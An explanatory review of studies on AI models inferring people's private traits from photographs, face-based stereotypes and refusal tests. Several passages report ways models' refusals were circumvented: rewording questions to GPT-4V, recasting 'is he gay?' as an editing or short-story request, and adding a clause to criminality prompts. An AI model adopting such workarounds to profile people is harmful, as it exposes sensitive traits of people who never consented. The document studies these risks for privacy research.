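Just under 2% of Americans live in Colorado, so the odds that a photographed American kitchen is there start at about 1 to 56. If Colorado tax forms are a thousand times as common in Colorado kitchens as in other American ones, seeing one in the photo raises the odds to about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. A positive result from a face classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity multiplies the odds by only 4 (80% divided by 20%).

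A picture can contain strong clues to a person's religion, health or politics, such as a prayer mat, a box of insulin pens or a party's poster in the window. But most pictures contain no such clues, so a model's score on a benchmark depends heavily on which pictures the benchmark's makers chose.

### Strangers' rooms on Reddit

Tömekçe and colleagues took their pictures from Reddit, where people usually post under pseudonyms, choosing forums likely to have suitable images. They labelled the pictures themselves and rated the difficulty of each label from 1 to 5. Labels rated 1 to 3 needed only reasoning, while those rated 4 or 5 also needed an online search. After they checked the labels against each poster's last 100 comments, 554 labels remained, 133 of which had needed a search.

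That check couldn't confirm labels for traits that the comments didn't mention. If someone never mentioned money on Reddit, for example, their income label still came from the researchers' impression of a room.

The table shows how often three of the seven models matched the labels. CogAgent-VQA was the best of the five open-weight models, and Gemini-Pro was Google's model at the time.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
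|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Place of the picture | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Home location | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |

GPT-4V's overall accuracy of 77.6% is partly due to the mix of questions. Almost a quarter of the labels were for sex, the attribute it inferred best, and without them its accuracy is about 73%. The scoring also counted a place as correct if the country was right, even when the label named a city or state. At that finer level, GPT-4V located only 58.4% of homes. Letting it zoom in on details, as in the kitchen example, added 6.5 percentage points.

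Marital status is the attribute closest to sexual orientation, but the score only measures whether the model could tell that someone had a partner, not the partner's sex. It is also based on only 26 labels, and GPT-4V got 18 of them right. Gemini-Pro scored 26.9%, well below a coin flip, presumably because it often declined to guess. The researchers noticed that when asked about a person's sex, it often answered that nothing could be inferred if nobody was in the picture.

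The models ranked in nearly the same order as they did on MMMU, a general test of visual reasoning. Tömekçe and colleagues concluded that more capable models would be better at inferring private facts. All seven models date from early 2024 or before, so current models could probably score higher than 77.6% on the same pictures.

When the researchers asked their questions plainly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of them on safety grounds and answered 20.6% correctly. Rewording the request cut refusals to 1.2% and raised accuracy to 76.0%. Adding guidance on how to reason eliminated refusals and raised accuracy to the final 77.6%.

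Refusals explain only part of the difference. GPT-4V correctly answered only about 45% of the plain questions it did not refuse, compared with 77% after the rewording. It may have refused the easier questions more often, or answered the others too vaguely to score. Someone who tested the model with plain questions would have underestimated it both because it refused some of them and because its other answers were worse.

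### Ten photographs and the owner's own answers

A year later, *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAPI, a dataset with self-reported labels. Its 251 volunteers, from 31 occupations, each supplied ten photographs and described themselves on twelve attributes. Three of these concern health (hygiene habits, daily routine and general health status). The others are age, sex, region, spending power, income, occupation, social activity, leadership tendency and MBTI personality type.

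The researchers compared two ways of using a model. The simpler one gave the model all ten pictures with a single carefully written prompt. The other used HolmesEye, a system they built, in which a vision-language model describes the pictures one at a time and in groups of three, and a language model combines the descriptions into a profile and generates questions about whatever is missing. They also asked 50 educated people, who could use search engines, to judge 50 of the volunteers. The table gives scores out of 100.

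| Traits | Human judges | HolmesEye with GPT-4o | HolmesEye with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, region | 86.3 | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| Health | 78.9 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Money and work | 69.3 | 87.3 | 92.3 |
| Psychology | 67.5 | 76.8 | 85.6 |
| Average | 75.5 | 84.7 | 90.5 |

With a single prompt, GPT-4o averaged 75.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.7, close to the human judges, so most of the models' lead came from the HolmesEye procedure. The procedure also helped weaker models. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, scored 78.5 with HolmesEye, higher than GPT-4o with a single prompt.

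There are two reasons to discount the 15-point gap between people and the best system. The human judges saw only 50 volunteers, while the models' figures are identical to their averages over all 251. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top-scoring model, also graded the answers on age, region, occupation and MBTI type, including its own.

The scores give partial credit for near misses on health, income and other graded traits, so they aren't percentages of correct answers. A model that rated everyone fairly healthy could score well if most of the volunteers were, and Liu and colleagues compare their system with people and other models but not with a constant guess. The score of 87.8 for health status is evidence that the system can place people roughly on a scale, but it doesn't measure whether a model could detect HIV or depression.

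The researchers asked volunteers for photographs that subtly reflected the twelve attributes, then checked that the pictures matched their labels. Some volunteers preferred not to share their own photographs and supplied similar, publicly available ones instead. This protected them, but part of the dataset therefore consists of pictures chosen to illustrate a person's life rather than taken during it.

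The selection also affects the finding that more pictures help. In a test on 50 volunteers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.2 with five photographs to 79.7 with ten, then barely changed with an eleventh. More pictures should help with any album, but the score would probably rise more slowly with random snapshots. If people choose ten pictures to hint at twelve traits, removing half of the pictures also removes deliberate hints.

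On the PAPI photographs, a specialised program for estimating age from faces scored 56.4, and a vision-language model with a simple prompt scored 70.2. Most of the photographs showed their owner only indirectly, so the face program had little to work with. The result is evidence that vision-language models can use more of a picture than the face, but it doesn't show that they read faces better. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o systematically placed too many people in the higher social and economic categories.

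### Invented people

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, a benchmark of more than 500 invented social media users. A language model gives each user twelve attributes, including religion, health and income, in proportions meant to resemble real populations. Later steps produce fictional events in the user's life, posts about those events and a description of a matching picture, which an image generator then draws.

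Six models (versions of Qwen, GPT-4o, Gemini, Doubao, Grok and GLM) tried to recover the attributes, once from text alone and once from text and pictures. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the six models.

| Attribute | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 93 |
| Age | 7 | 44 |
| Appearance | 4 | 29 |
| Health | 35 | 43 |
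| Religion | 49 | 53 |
| Income | 1 | 2 |
| Hobbies | 70 | 62 |

Adding pictures greatly raised the score for sex, but the text-only score of 19 exaggerates the gain. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the models probably gave no answer in most cases when they had only text. Pictures added only four points for religion and eight for health, the two special-category traits in the set. The invented users' writing already contained most of the usable clues to their religion.

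No model scored above 6 for income on PRISM, and the human judges in a smaller comparison scored zero. Yet GPT-4V matched 46% of the income labels on Reddit, and HolmesEye scored 94 for income on PAPI. Improvements between models can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o did well on PAPI but scored 0.1 on PRISM. More likely, PRISM's posts contained almost nothing about income, or its scoring required a near-exact match. A claim that models can infer income from photographs is hard to interpret without knowing which pictures were used and how answers were scored.

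Because the users are invented, the researchers know every attribute exactly and nobody loses any privacy. The same user can appear with and without pictures, which makes the effect of adding pictures easy to isolate. The benchmark also shows that models can combine scattered clues.

The benchmark can't show how often real people reveal these traits. If a language model associates Buddhists with temples and incense, the Buddhists it invents will post about them, and another model with similar training will recognise them as Buddhist. A real Buddhist may post mainly about football. The score for religion therefore partly measures whether the two models share the same stereotypes. Li and colleagues name Qwen and Doubao among the generators, and models from both families were also tested. The two judges were a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

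The comparison with people also needs correcting. Twenty graduate students in computer science averaged 37.1 on a subset of the profiles, and Li and colleagues report 54.3 for Gemini, but the twelve scores listed for Gemini average 49.2. Averaging the other three models' scores in the same way puts them two to five points ahead of the students, not ten or more. The students beat all four models on education and relationship status, while the models did better on religion, scoring 42 to 55 against the students' 30.

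More recent benchmarks use newer models and much more material per person, but the people are still invented. For *PAL-Bench*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated photo albums for 50 people, averaging 733 pictures each. The systems received captions, any text legible in the pictures, dates, rough locations and numbered faces, and had to work out facts about the owner without being told which facts to look for. The best system, built on GPT-5.4, recovered about 61% of the facts, compared with 40% for a single pass through the album by a language model.

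The best system still recovered about 62% of the facts about the owner when the researchers hid all the faces, but its score fell by 26.5 points when they hid the text instead. Most of the information came from shop receipts, badges and screenshots. This result overstates the role of text in real life, because 82% of the generated pictures contained readable text, compared with a median of 17% in the real albums of ten volunteers.

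The same volunteers listed 120 facts about themselves that their albums revealed. For 101 of these, the evidence was spread over several photographs, with a median of four. Someone who checks each picture before posting it could therefore miss what the collection reveals. Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025), in *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, showed the same problem with photographs of celebrities by linking open-weight models' answers about separate pictures into timelines of a person's activities.

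One of Yan and colleagues' examples comes close to inferring sexual orientation. The photo album contains a restaurant reservation in a man's name, a picture of an unnamed man at dinner, more pictures of him at weekends and family occasions, and, months later, a birthday card that connects the name to the face. Together, the pictures show that he is the album owner's partner. If the owner is also a man, they reveal a same-sex relationship without any need to judge whether a face looks gay. The systems were poor at matching names to faces, succeeding in little more than a quarter of the hard cases, but three of them got the relationship right for 84% to 99% of the people they had matched correctly.

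These recovery rates measure how many true facts a system finds, but not how many false ones it adds. A profile with 61% of the facts about a person could also contain many false claims, which would lower its precision.

Some phone assistants send a stream of screenshots to a model in the cloud. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the company running the model could learn about the user from them. The researchers invented 50 users with 25 kinds of attributes, some about health, and inserted their details into screenshots from 16 apps. Models reconstructed about 70% of the profiles' contents. Hiding sensitive parts of the screen that the assistant didn't need reduced successful profiling by up to 58% and task performance by about 8%.

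### Traits that aren't in the picture

All these benchmarks test traits for which the researchers had an answer. In everyday use, most pictures a model receives will reveal nothing about a given trait, and the model needs to detect that. *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,000 pictures from Flickr. For each picture, the researchers asked three small open-weight models whether each of 67 private attributes was present or absent. The attributes ranged from hair colour and tattoos to signatures and sexual orientation.

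The models rarely missed an attribute that the human annotators had marked as present. But they reported many attributes that the annotators had not marked, so precision was much lower for "present" than for "absent", where it was close to 1. Qwen2.5-VL, with seven billion parameters, agreed most with the annotators, and Gemma 3, with four billion, agreed least.

Some of the apparent false alarms were human mistakes. Only one annotator had checked each picture against a long list of attributes, and must sometimes have overlooked one. The researchers took five attributes on which the models agreed and re-examined 50 disputed pictures for each. The models were right about age group in 64% of the disputed cases, but about gender in only 18%. They had often assigned a gender to a statue, a doll or a drawing.

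For sexual orientation, the paper plots each model's result on a chart but doesn't state the numbers in its text. The chart shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which can be high even when most of the pictures a model flags are false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 8,000 pictures reveal someone's orientation. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 45 of those pictures correctly and 795 others wrongly, so about 5% of its flags would be right.

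Models in this test also only had to judge whether a picture reveals a person's orientation. A model could answer "present" for a wedding photograph without saying whether the couple was gay or straight. The labels came from annotators who had never met the people shown. A model with a good score would be useful for warning people before they post a picture, but the score would not be evidence that the model can tell who is gay.

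Larger models also tend to over-report private information. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, asked people and models which of 22 kinds of private information someone could infer from each of 65 pictures. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, reported most kinds more often than the people did, but under-reported race and ethnicity. On the group of attributes that includes sexual orientation, religion, politics and health, people agreed with each other 94.5% of the time and with the models 78.6% of the time.

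Sixty-five pictures are too few for precise estimates, and the study didn't have the models name the trait. Still, a model that wrongly classifies a picture as revealing someone's religion seems more likely to guess that religion. This is the error that matters most to a person whose photographs contain no clue, and a benchmark built only from revealing pictures can't detect it.

### The price of a profile

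Before these models existed, an investigator could study a stranger's photographs by hand, but the time this took gave most people some protection. Tömekçe and colleagues spent about 40 hours labelling their dataset, work they valued at $1,400. GPT-4V processed it in five minutes for $12, which they calculated was 480 times faster and about 117 times cheaper.

The comparison favors the model because the researchers had to search pictures for clues to any attribute, while GPT-4V only answered questions for which they had already found an answer. The speed advantage was much smaller on other benchmarks. HolmesEye took about three and a half minutes per person on PAPI, compared with eleven and a half for the human judges. On PRISM, Gemini, which had the best score, took 196 minutes to do work that took the students 486.

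But the price matters more than the speed, because anyone can run many copies of a model at once. Guessing one attribute for a million people would have cost about $22,000 with GPT-4V, at roughly two cents per answer, compared with $2.5 million at the researchers' own hourly rate. At two cents per answer, even a very inaccurate search is affordable, and the person paying for it doesn't suffer the consequences of the wrong answers.

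### The missing test

The table shows which of these studies cover the four most sensitive traits and where their labels came from. It also includes one study of social media accounts for comparison. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 looked up 1,384 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) whose owners had given their details in a survey. GPT-4o correctly inferred political orientation more than half the time, but o3 did not. Both models worked from whatever the accounts contained, so the study doesn't test what they can infer from photographs alone.

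| Study | Sexual orientation | Religion | Politics | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tömekçe and colleagues, Reddit pictures | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Liu and colleagues, PAPI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Self-reported |
| Li and colleagues, PRISM | Not covered | Invented | Not covered | Invented |
| Hrynenko and colleagues, Flickr pictures | Annotators, presence only | Annotators, presence only | Annotators, presence only | Annotators, presence only |
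| *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, X accounts | Not covered | Not covered | Survey | Not covered |

PAPI checked what models inferred about health from pictures against people's own accounts of themselves, and none of the studies did this for any of the other traits. MultiPriv, which tests whether models can link information about one person across several images, doesn't make this comparison for sexual orientation either.

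No published study appears to have measured how accurately a 2026 frontier model infers sexual orientation from photographs of people who have stated their own orientation. *Physiognomy Revisited* comes closest, since it tested current commercial models on sexual orientation, but it used generated faces. The dating-site studies used people's own statements, but they tested classifiers trained only for this task. Any accuracy figure for today's chatbots on this question is extrapolated from a different system or a different trait.

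The gap is partly deliberate. Tömekçe and colleagues left out race and mental health on ethical grounds and kept their dataset private. Li and colleagues argue that asking people to consent to a test of how far a model can violate their privacy is paradoxical and often impossible, but 251 people agreed to such a test of their health and income for PAPI. Openly gay, bisexual and straight adults could agree to a similar test of their orientation, preferably with photographs sampled at random from their albums. People who conceal their orientation could hardly take part, so even a well-designed study would not show how accurate the models are for them.

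## What current models associate with a gay or straight face

Researchers have measured what some of today's chatbots associate with looking gay or straight, but not how often chatbots are right about a real person's orientation. A strong association can still be wrong. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol et al., 2024) distinguishes predicting how the average person would perceive a face from predicting what is true of the person. If most people assume that a man with an earring is gay, a model that has learned that assumption will agree with them, but whether it is right depends on who actually wears earrings.

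A stereotype, in this sense, is an inference that matches what people expect. It can also be accurate, meaning that it matches the self-reported label, because some stereotypes are partly true. But a test that uses people's expectations as its standard can't measure how often this happens.

### Refusing to guess, agreeing to draw

*Physiognomy Revisited* provides the most direct evidence on sexual orientation. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh asked two commercial image models, one from OpenAI's GPT family and one from Google's Gemini family, to edit each of 1,002 AI-generated faces. Each request named a race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) and an orientation (gay or straight), giving eight combinations.

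The models refused nearly every time the researchers showed them pictures and asked who was gay, but they mostly complied when asked to make a face look gay. Eight versions of 1,002 faces from each of two models would come to 16,032 images. The researchers later collected 28,472 written descriptions, one from each model per image, which implies about 14,236 images. This suggests the models refused roughly one image request in nine.

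GPT refused much more often than Gemini. In a smaller check with photographs of 100 real people, GPT refused 21.25% of the requests and Gemini 2.75%. GPT's refusal rate also differed between "gay" and "straight" requests and between races, and neither model's refusals were fully predictable. The reason given in one refusal, that such an edit would "perpetuate harmful stereotypes", applies equally to the thousands of edits the models did make.

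When the researchers replaced orientation with criminality, refusals depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Under the first prompt, GPT refused 79.3% of requests to make a face look like that of a Black person with a criminal record, compared with 17.3% for a Black person without one. The researchers then kept the central request but added an instruction not to draw mugshots, signs or placards, and both models complied with more than 97% of requests.

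The asymmetry probably arises because "Is this man gay?" closely resembles the questions developers train models to refuse, while "make him look gay" resembles ordinary photo editing. Datta and colleagues conclude that refusal risks being a "fig leaf" over the underlying stereotypes. This seems a little harsh, because refusing to label a stranger gives that person some protection, whatever the model has learned.

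### The separability test

A model could comply by changing each face arbitrarily, with no consistent difference between the "gay" and "straight" versions. The researchers therefore tested whether a classifier could tell the two sets of images apart.

They split the "straight" images into two groups and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Both groups came from the same request, so there was no real difference to learn, and accuracy on new images should be about 50%. A much higher score would have meant the test was flawed. They repeated this with two groups of "gay" images, then trained a classifier to tell a "gay" group from a "straight" one. If the image model had treated the two words alike, this score would also have been about 50%.

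Most cells in the table contain a range because the results come from two types of classifier. The table includes Qwen, an open-weight image model that the researchers added later and that refused no requests.

| Image model | Straight against straight | Gay against gay | Straight against gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50–52% | 50–53% | 83–84% |
| GPT | 51% | 50–52% | 87–88% |
| Qwen | 48–51% | 51% | 84–90% |

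The right-hand column measures how well the classifier could recover the word researchers had typed in the prompt, since generated faces have no sexual orientation. The headline figures from the dating-site study look similar but measure something else. A score of 88% means the classifier usually could recover the word, which is good evidence that the image models associate a consistent look with gay people but no evidence that the association is accurate.

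The researchers also cropped the images to the face and repeated the test, to exclude background clues such as a rainbow flag on a wall. The score was 85%, with 52% for the control. In a subset of GPT's images, the "gay" and "straight" faces differed in mouth width and opening. Keeping only the middle 60% of faces by mouth opening reduced the score to 72%. Expression therefore seems to be part of the pattern, though a smaller sample can also lower a classifier's accuracy. Faces with similar mouth opening can also still differ in other aspects of a smile.

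The criminality experiment shows why these checks were necessary. With the first prompt, a classifier separated GPT's "criminal" faces from its "innocent" ones with 97% accuracy, but GPT had added booking placards and mugshot backgrounds. Once the prompt ruled these out, accuracy fell to about 86%, still far above chance.

Qwen produced a consistent gay look but not a consistent criminal one. It also complied with every criminality request, yet classifiers separated its "criminal" and "innocent" faces only 54% to 61% of the time. This partly answers the objection that the test is unfair because a model that complies has to change something to make one face look gay and another look straight. The criminality results suggest that a model can comply with such a request without producing a consistent look.

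### Hair, skin and invented careers

Datta and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find where in the face the difference lay. This method starts from a blank reference image, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how much each pixel changes the classifier's output along the way. The researchers then totalled these contributions for each part of the face.

On female-presenting faces, hair accounted for about 49% of the total and skin for 35% to 37%. On male-presenting faces, hair accounted for 22% to 27% and skin for 52% to 58%. The eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth contributed less than 2% each. The researchers connect the result for women to the old stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

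That reading is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. They are totals for each region, so large regions tend to score highly, and long hair fills more of a picture than short hair. They also show only how much a region contributed, not which haircut counted as gay. "Skin" may include make-up and beard shadow as well as complexion. The researchers used software to sort the faces by gender, so a woman generated with short hair could easily have ended up among the men.

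The researchers gave the edited images back to GPT and Gemini without mentioning the edit, and asked for a three-to-five-sentence character sketch of the person's job, personality, hobbies and habits. Jobs in fashion, theatre and clothing appeared more often in sketches of the "gay" images, and contact sports such as soccer appeared more often in sketches of the "straight" ones. The models disproportionately described men edited to look gay as jewellery designers and fashion stylists, and more often described women edited to look straight as nurses.

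None of these requests contained the word "gay". The image model had represented the word as a certain look, and the text model assigned careers based on that look. A user who could not get an answer to "is he gay?" might therefore get a strong hint by asking for a short story about the man in the picture.

The strength of this hint is unclear, however. The paper compares the jobs by log-odds ratio, which measures relative frequency, so a job can stand out even if it is rare in both sets of sketches. The sketches also describe faces that had already been edited towards a stereotype, so an ordinary photograph of a gay man might produce weaker associations or none. The study's check on 100 real photographs doesn't resolve this, because it measured only how the models handled the editing requests.

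### Learning what people think

People have a similar stereotype. Research cited by De La Mare, a psychologist at the University of Stirling, found that people tend to judge a face as gay when it looks atypical for its sex, with a small to medium effect. People who hold this stereotype presumably wrote some of the captions that vision-language models learn from.

Wolfe and colleagues traced this influence in 43 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Many image generators and some chatbots have used CLIP as a component. The researchers took 1,004 artificial faces that at least 30 people each had rated on 34 attributes, including how gay the face looked. For each face they calculated

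association = similarity to "a photo of someone who is [attribute]" − similarity to a photo of someone who is the opposite

and measured how closely the resulting ranking of the faces correlated with the human one.

The average correlation for "gay" was 0.30 in models trained on 80 million captioned images, 0.41 with about 400 million, and 0.49 with 2.3 billion. For "trustworthy", it rose from −0.06 to 0.04 to 0.36. Model size made no detectable difference. Across all attributes, the best predictor of what CLIP learned was how much the human raters agreed with one another.

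More data may therefore not fix the problem. If a caption calls someone gay because the writer thought he looked it, adding more captions like it teaches the model more about the writers' assumptions. Some captions do state facts, such as those on wedding pictures posted by the couple, but we can't use the 0.49 to separate fact from stereotype, because the only standard was the raters' opinion.

The stereotypes in image generators don't always match the ones in people's judgements of faces. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) describes a *Wired* investigation from April 2024 which found that DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Sora often drew queer people in clichéd ways, for example with purple hair. Wolfe and colleagues tested the older generator Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo and found that its "gay" portraits mostly lacked the look that human raters associate with being gay. A generator can reproduce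 a cliché about style, such as purple hair, without having learned anything about faces.

The same person can also get a different judgement from a different photograph. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 18,000 synthetic faces that varied independently in age, sex, race, smile, lighting and pose. Smiling changed CLIP's judgements of traits such as friendliness more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The study didn't cover sexual orientation, but if a smile affects a model's judgements of character, it probably affects other judgements too, and GPT's "gay" and "straight" faces did differ around the mouth.

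### Thirteen experiments on character

The best evidence that current chatbots make such judgements concerns competence and trustworthiness. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji ran thirteen experiments with almost 8,000 trials for *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (*PNAS Nexus*, August 2026).

Most of the faces came from earlier research in which psychologists used people's ratings of many faces to work out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, then altered computer-generated faces to have more or less of those features. Lehr and colleagues showed a model two versions of a face and asked, for example, which person was more competent. The versions differed by two, four or six standard deviations, so some pairs looked very alike and others were obviously different. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever picture comes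 first.

The first seven experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It picked the more competent-looking face 87.8% of the time and the more trustworthy-looking one 72.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The odds ratios against chance are 7.2 and 2.7, and the researchers count anything above 4 as large. The pattern extended to twelve related traits, such as "lazy" and "sincere". In tests with rhesus macaques, GPT-4o also called the monkeys that people had rated as nice more trustworthy in 66% of trials, which makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing published ratings of particular human faces.

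Lehr and colleagues then tested higher-stakes judgments. When asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or the operator of a Ponzi scheme, GPT-4o chose the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time, and 91.1% of the time for the pairs that differed most. In another experiment, they asked it whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The last six experiments repeated the competence and hiring tests on three newer models. The table shows how often each model chose the more competent-looking face.

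| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, most similar pairs | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

The newer models based their advice on faces more consistently than GPT-4o did, and GPT-5 almost always did so. Despite their better reasoning, the newer models still used faces to choose a pension manager, though a face is no basis for that choice.

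The comparison with people is less secure. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face in about 62.7% of the same pairs, well below GPT-4o's 87.8%. But nobody had given people this exact task. They had rated single faces on a nine-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings with a formula from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a common version of it,

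chance of choosing A over B = Φ((average for A − average for B) / √(variance for A + variance for B))

where Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. When raters disagree, the variances grow and the result moves towards 50%. The human figure therefore reflects differences between many people, while GPT-4o's reflects one model answering repeatedly. Some of the gap may mean only that a model agrees with itself more than people agree with one another. Lehr and colleagues raise this possibility and describe their figures as demonstrations, not precise comparisons.

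The prompts probably increased the effect as well, because they told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure and gave them no information except two faces. A real hiring system would also have a CV, which might outweigh the face. For the crime questions, the researchers ran a pilot and dropped any question that GPT-4o wouldn't answer, so the results don't show how often it would refuse such questions in general.

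The models that Datta and colleagues tested would rarely say which of two people was gay, but GPT-4o was willing to pick the more likely serial killer. Lehr and colleagues think that developers have trained models against well-known biases, such as those about race and gender, without making them generally reluctant to judge people unfairly. Banaji, who helped develop the idea of implicit bias in people, describes the models in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* as having an implicit system under a more "publicly expressible" one. The analogy describes the behaviour well, but refusal training that covers some requests and misses others would be enough to produce it, even without two systems.

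### Larger and newer models

*Physiognomy Revisited* tested small models, and its main experiments ran from 15 December 2025 to 5 January 2026. The researchers informally repeated some requests as late as 31 August 2026 and found similar patterns. Developers can change this kind of behaviour quickly, though. By March 2026, the web version of GPT was declining these edits, while the web version of Gemini still made them.

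Larger models have been tested on other traits. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) had 27 models judge people's personalities from videos and then asked which cues supported the judgement. Its "prejudice rate" is how often a model gave the right rating but got the cues wrong. The rate was 69.7% for GPT-4o, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 15.5% for GPT-5.5 and 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This result and the finding that newer models are more biased come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. The videos contained speech and behaviour, which are evidence about personality, while Lehr's faces contained no such evidence. A stronger model may well use evidence better when there is some, and still apply a stereotype more consistently when there is none. Asking a model to judge a stranger's sexual orientation from a portrait is closer to the case with no evidence.

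Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, offer a way to measure such associations without asking about them outright. A model sees two generated faces that differ in one feature and chooses which better fits a word, such as "criminal". The chosen face goes into the next round against a new variation, and so on for 2,000 rounds. If u is the model's unstated score for how well a face fits the word, the method assumes that

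chance of choosing the new face = 1 / (1 + e^(u(current) − u(new)))

Over many rounds, each face appears in proportion to e^u, so the faces that appear most often are the ones the model associates most strongly with the word. Cherep and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model, and found both familiar biases and new ones that direct questions had missed. The eight words they tested on faces included "trustworthy" and "intelligent" but not "gay". The same method could be used to test "gay" if the models would answer.

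Text-only tests do cover orientation. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had twelve models invent characters. Several tended to give gay men upper-class occupations and lesbians middle-class ones, and some, including GPT-5, often gave bisexual men lower-class ones. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four older models made most of the people they invented gay, bisexual or another sexual minority. Three of the models chose "heterosexual" more often for baby boomers than for any other generation, but even for boomers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it only 46% of the time and GPT-4o mini 18%.

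If a model labeled photographs in anything like those proportions, it would mislabel a great many straight people. But inventing a profile is different from guessing about a real person, and a model may add minority characters for variety.

### Being judged consistently

People easily mistake consistency for accuracy. If a chatbot gives the same answer to the same question ten times, the answer seems reliable, but the repetition shows only that it is consistent. It can still be wrong every time, like the reading on bathroom scales that always show five kilos too much.

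For the person being judged, a consistent error can be worse than a random one. Suppose a job applicant faces a more competent-looking rival ten times. If the employers tossed coins, the applicant's chance of losing all ten contests would be about 0.1%. If each employer judged independently at the human rate that Lehr and colleagues estimated, it would be about 0.9%. If every employer used GPT-5 and it chose at its average rate for competence, it would be about 56%. People's prejudices vary, so an applicant rejected by one employer may appeal to the next, but employers who all use the same model may all get the same result.

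The same problem undermines attempts to check a guess about orientation. Suppose 300 of 10,000 men are gay, and 30% of the gay men and 5% of the straight men fit a model's stereotype (these percentages are invented). The model would flag 90 gay men and 485 straight ones, and miss the other 210 gay men. If its mistakes were random, a second, independent check would cut the list to about 27 gay men and 24 straight ones. But a second check that used the same stereotype would flag the same men again, including all 485 straight ones, and so seem to confirm the first. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because GPT, Gemini and Qwen all produced recognisably different "gay" and "straight" faces, and they may have learned similar clichés from similar data.

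*Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) states that the output of GlanceFace, a model that rates personality from a photograph, reflects how people perceive a face and not what the person is like. It also says that nobody should use the model for high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that writes "he works as a fashion stylist" doesn't include such a warning.

A label can also affect later decisions, sometimes in unexpected directions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* collected 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six language models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ ones. In *Artificial Judgment* (2026), models rated LGBTQ political candidates as less electable on every issue tested. Both studies gave the models the person's orientation. If a model inferred it from a photograph instead, a straight man who fit the gay stereotype could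 be mislabeled and receive a lighter recommended sentence or a worse electability rating as a result.

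## Tests of whether models refuse

Most published figures on how reliably commercial models decline to guess people's traits come from the companies that train them. OpenAI publishes a system card for each major model, describing the model's risks and safety test results. Several of these cards give a score for "ungrounded inference", OpenAI's term for a conclusion about a person that the image or recording does not support. Each score combines many kinds of question, so the cards give no separate figure for sexual orientation, religion, politics or health.

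### A perfect score in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says the model should refuse to identify people in pictures, state their sensitive traits, such as age or race, or make ungrounded inferences about them. Its examples of questions that call for ungrounded inference are "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?"

Early versions of GPT-4V freely answered questions that asked it to infer sensitive traits from images. OpenAI had outside experts look for failures (red teaming), and they found that the model often produced stereotypes when it had to choose between options and explain its choice. When one tester asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about body weight and body positivity.

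OpenAI turned human-reviewed examples from this testing into training data. Each example paired a picture and a question with the answer OpenAI wanted. The answer to "What is this person's personality type?" was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." After this training, GPT-4V refused 100% of the ungrounded-inference requests in OpenAI's internal test and 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

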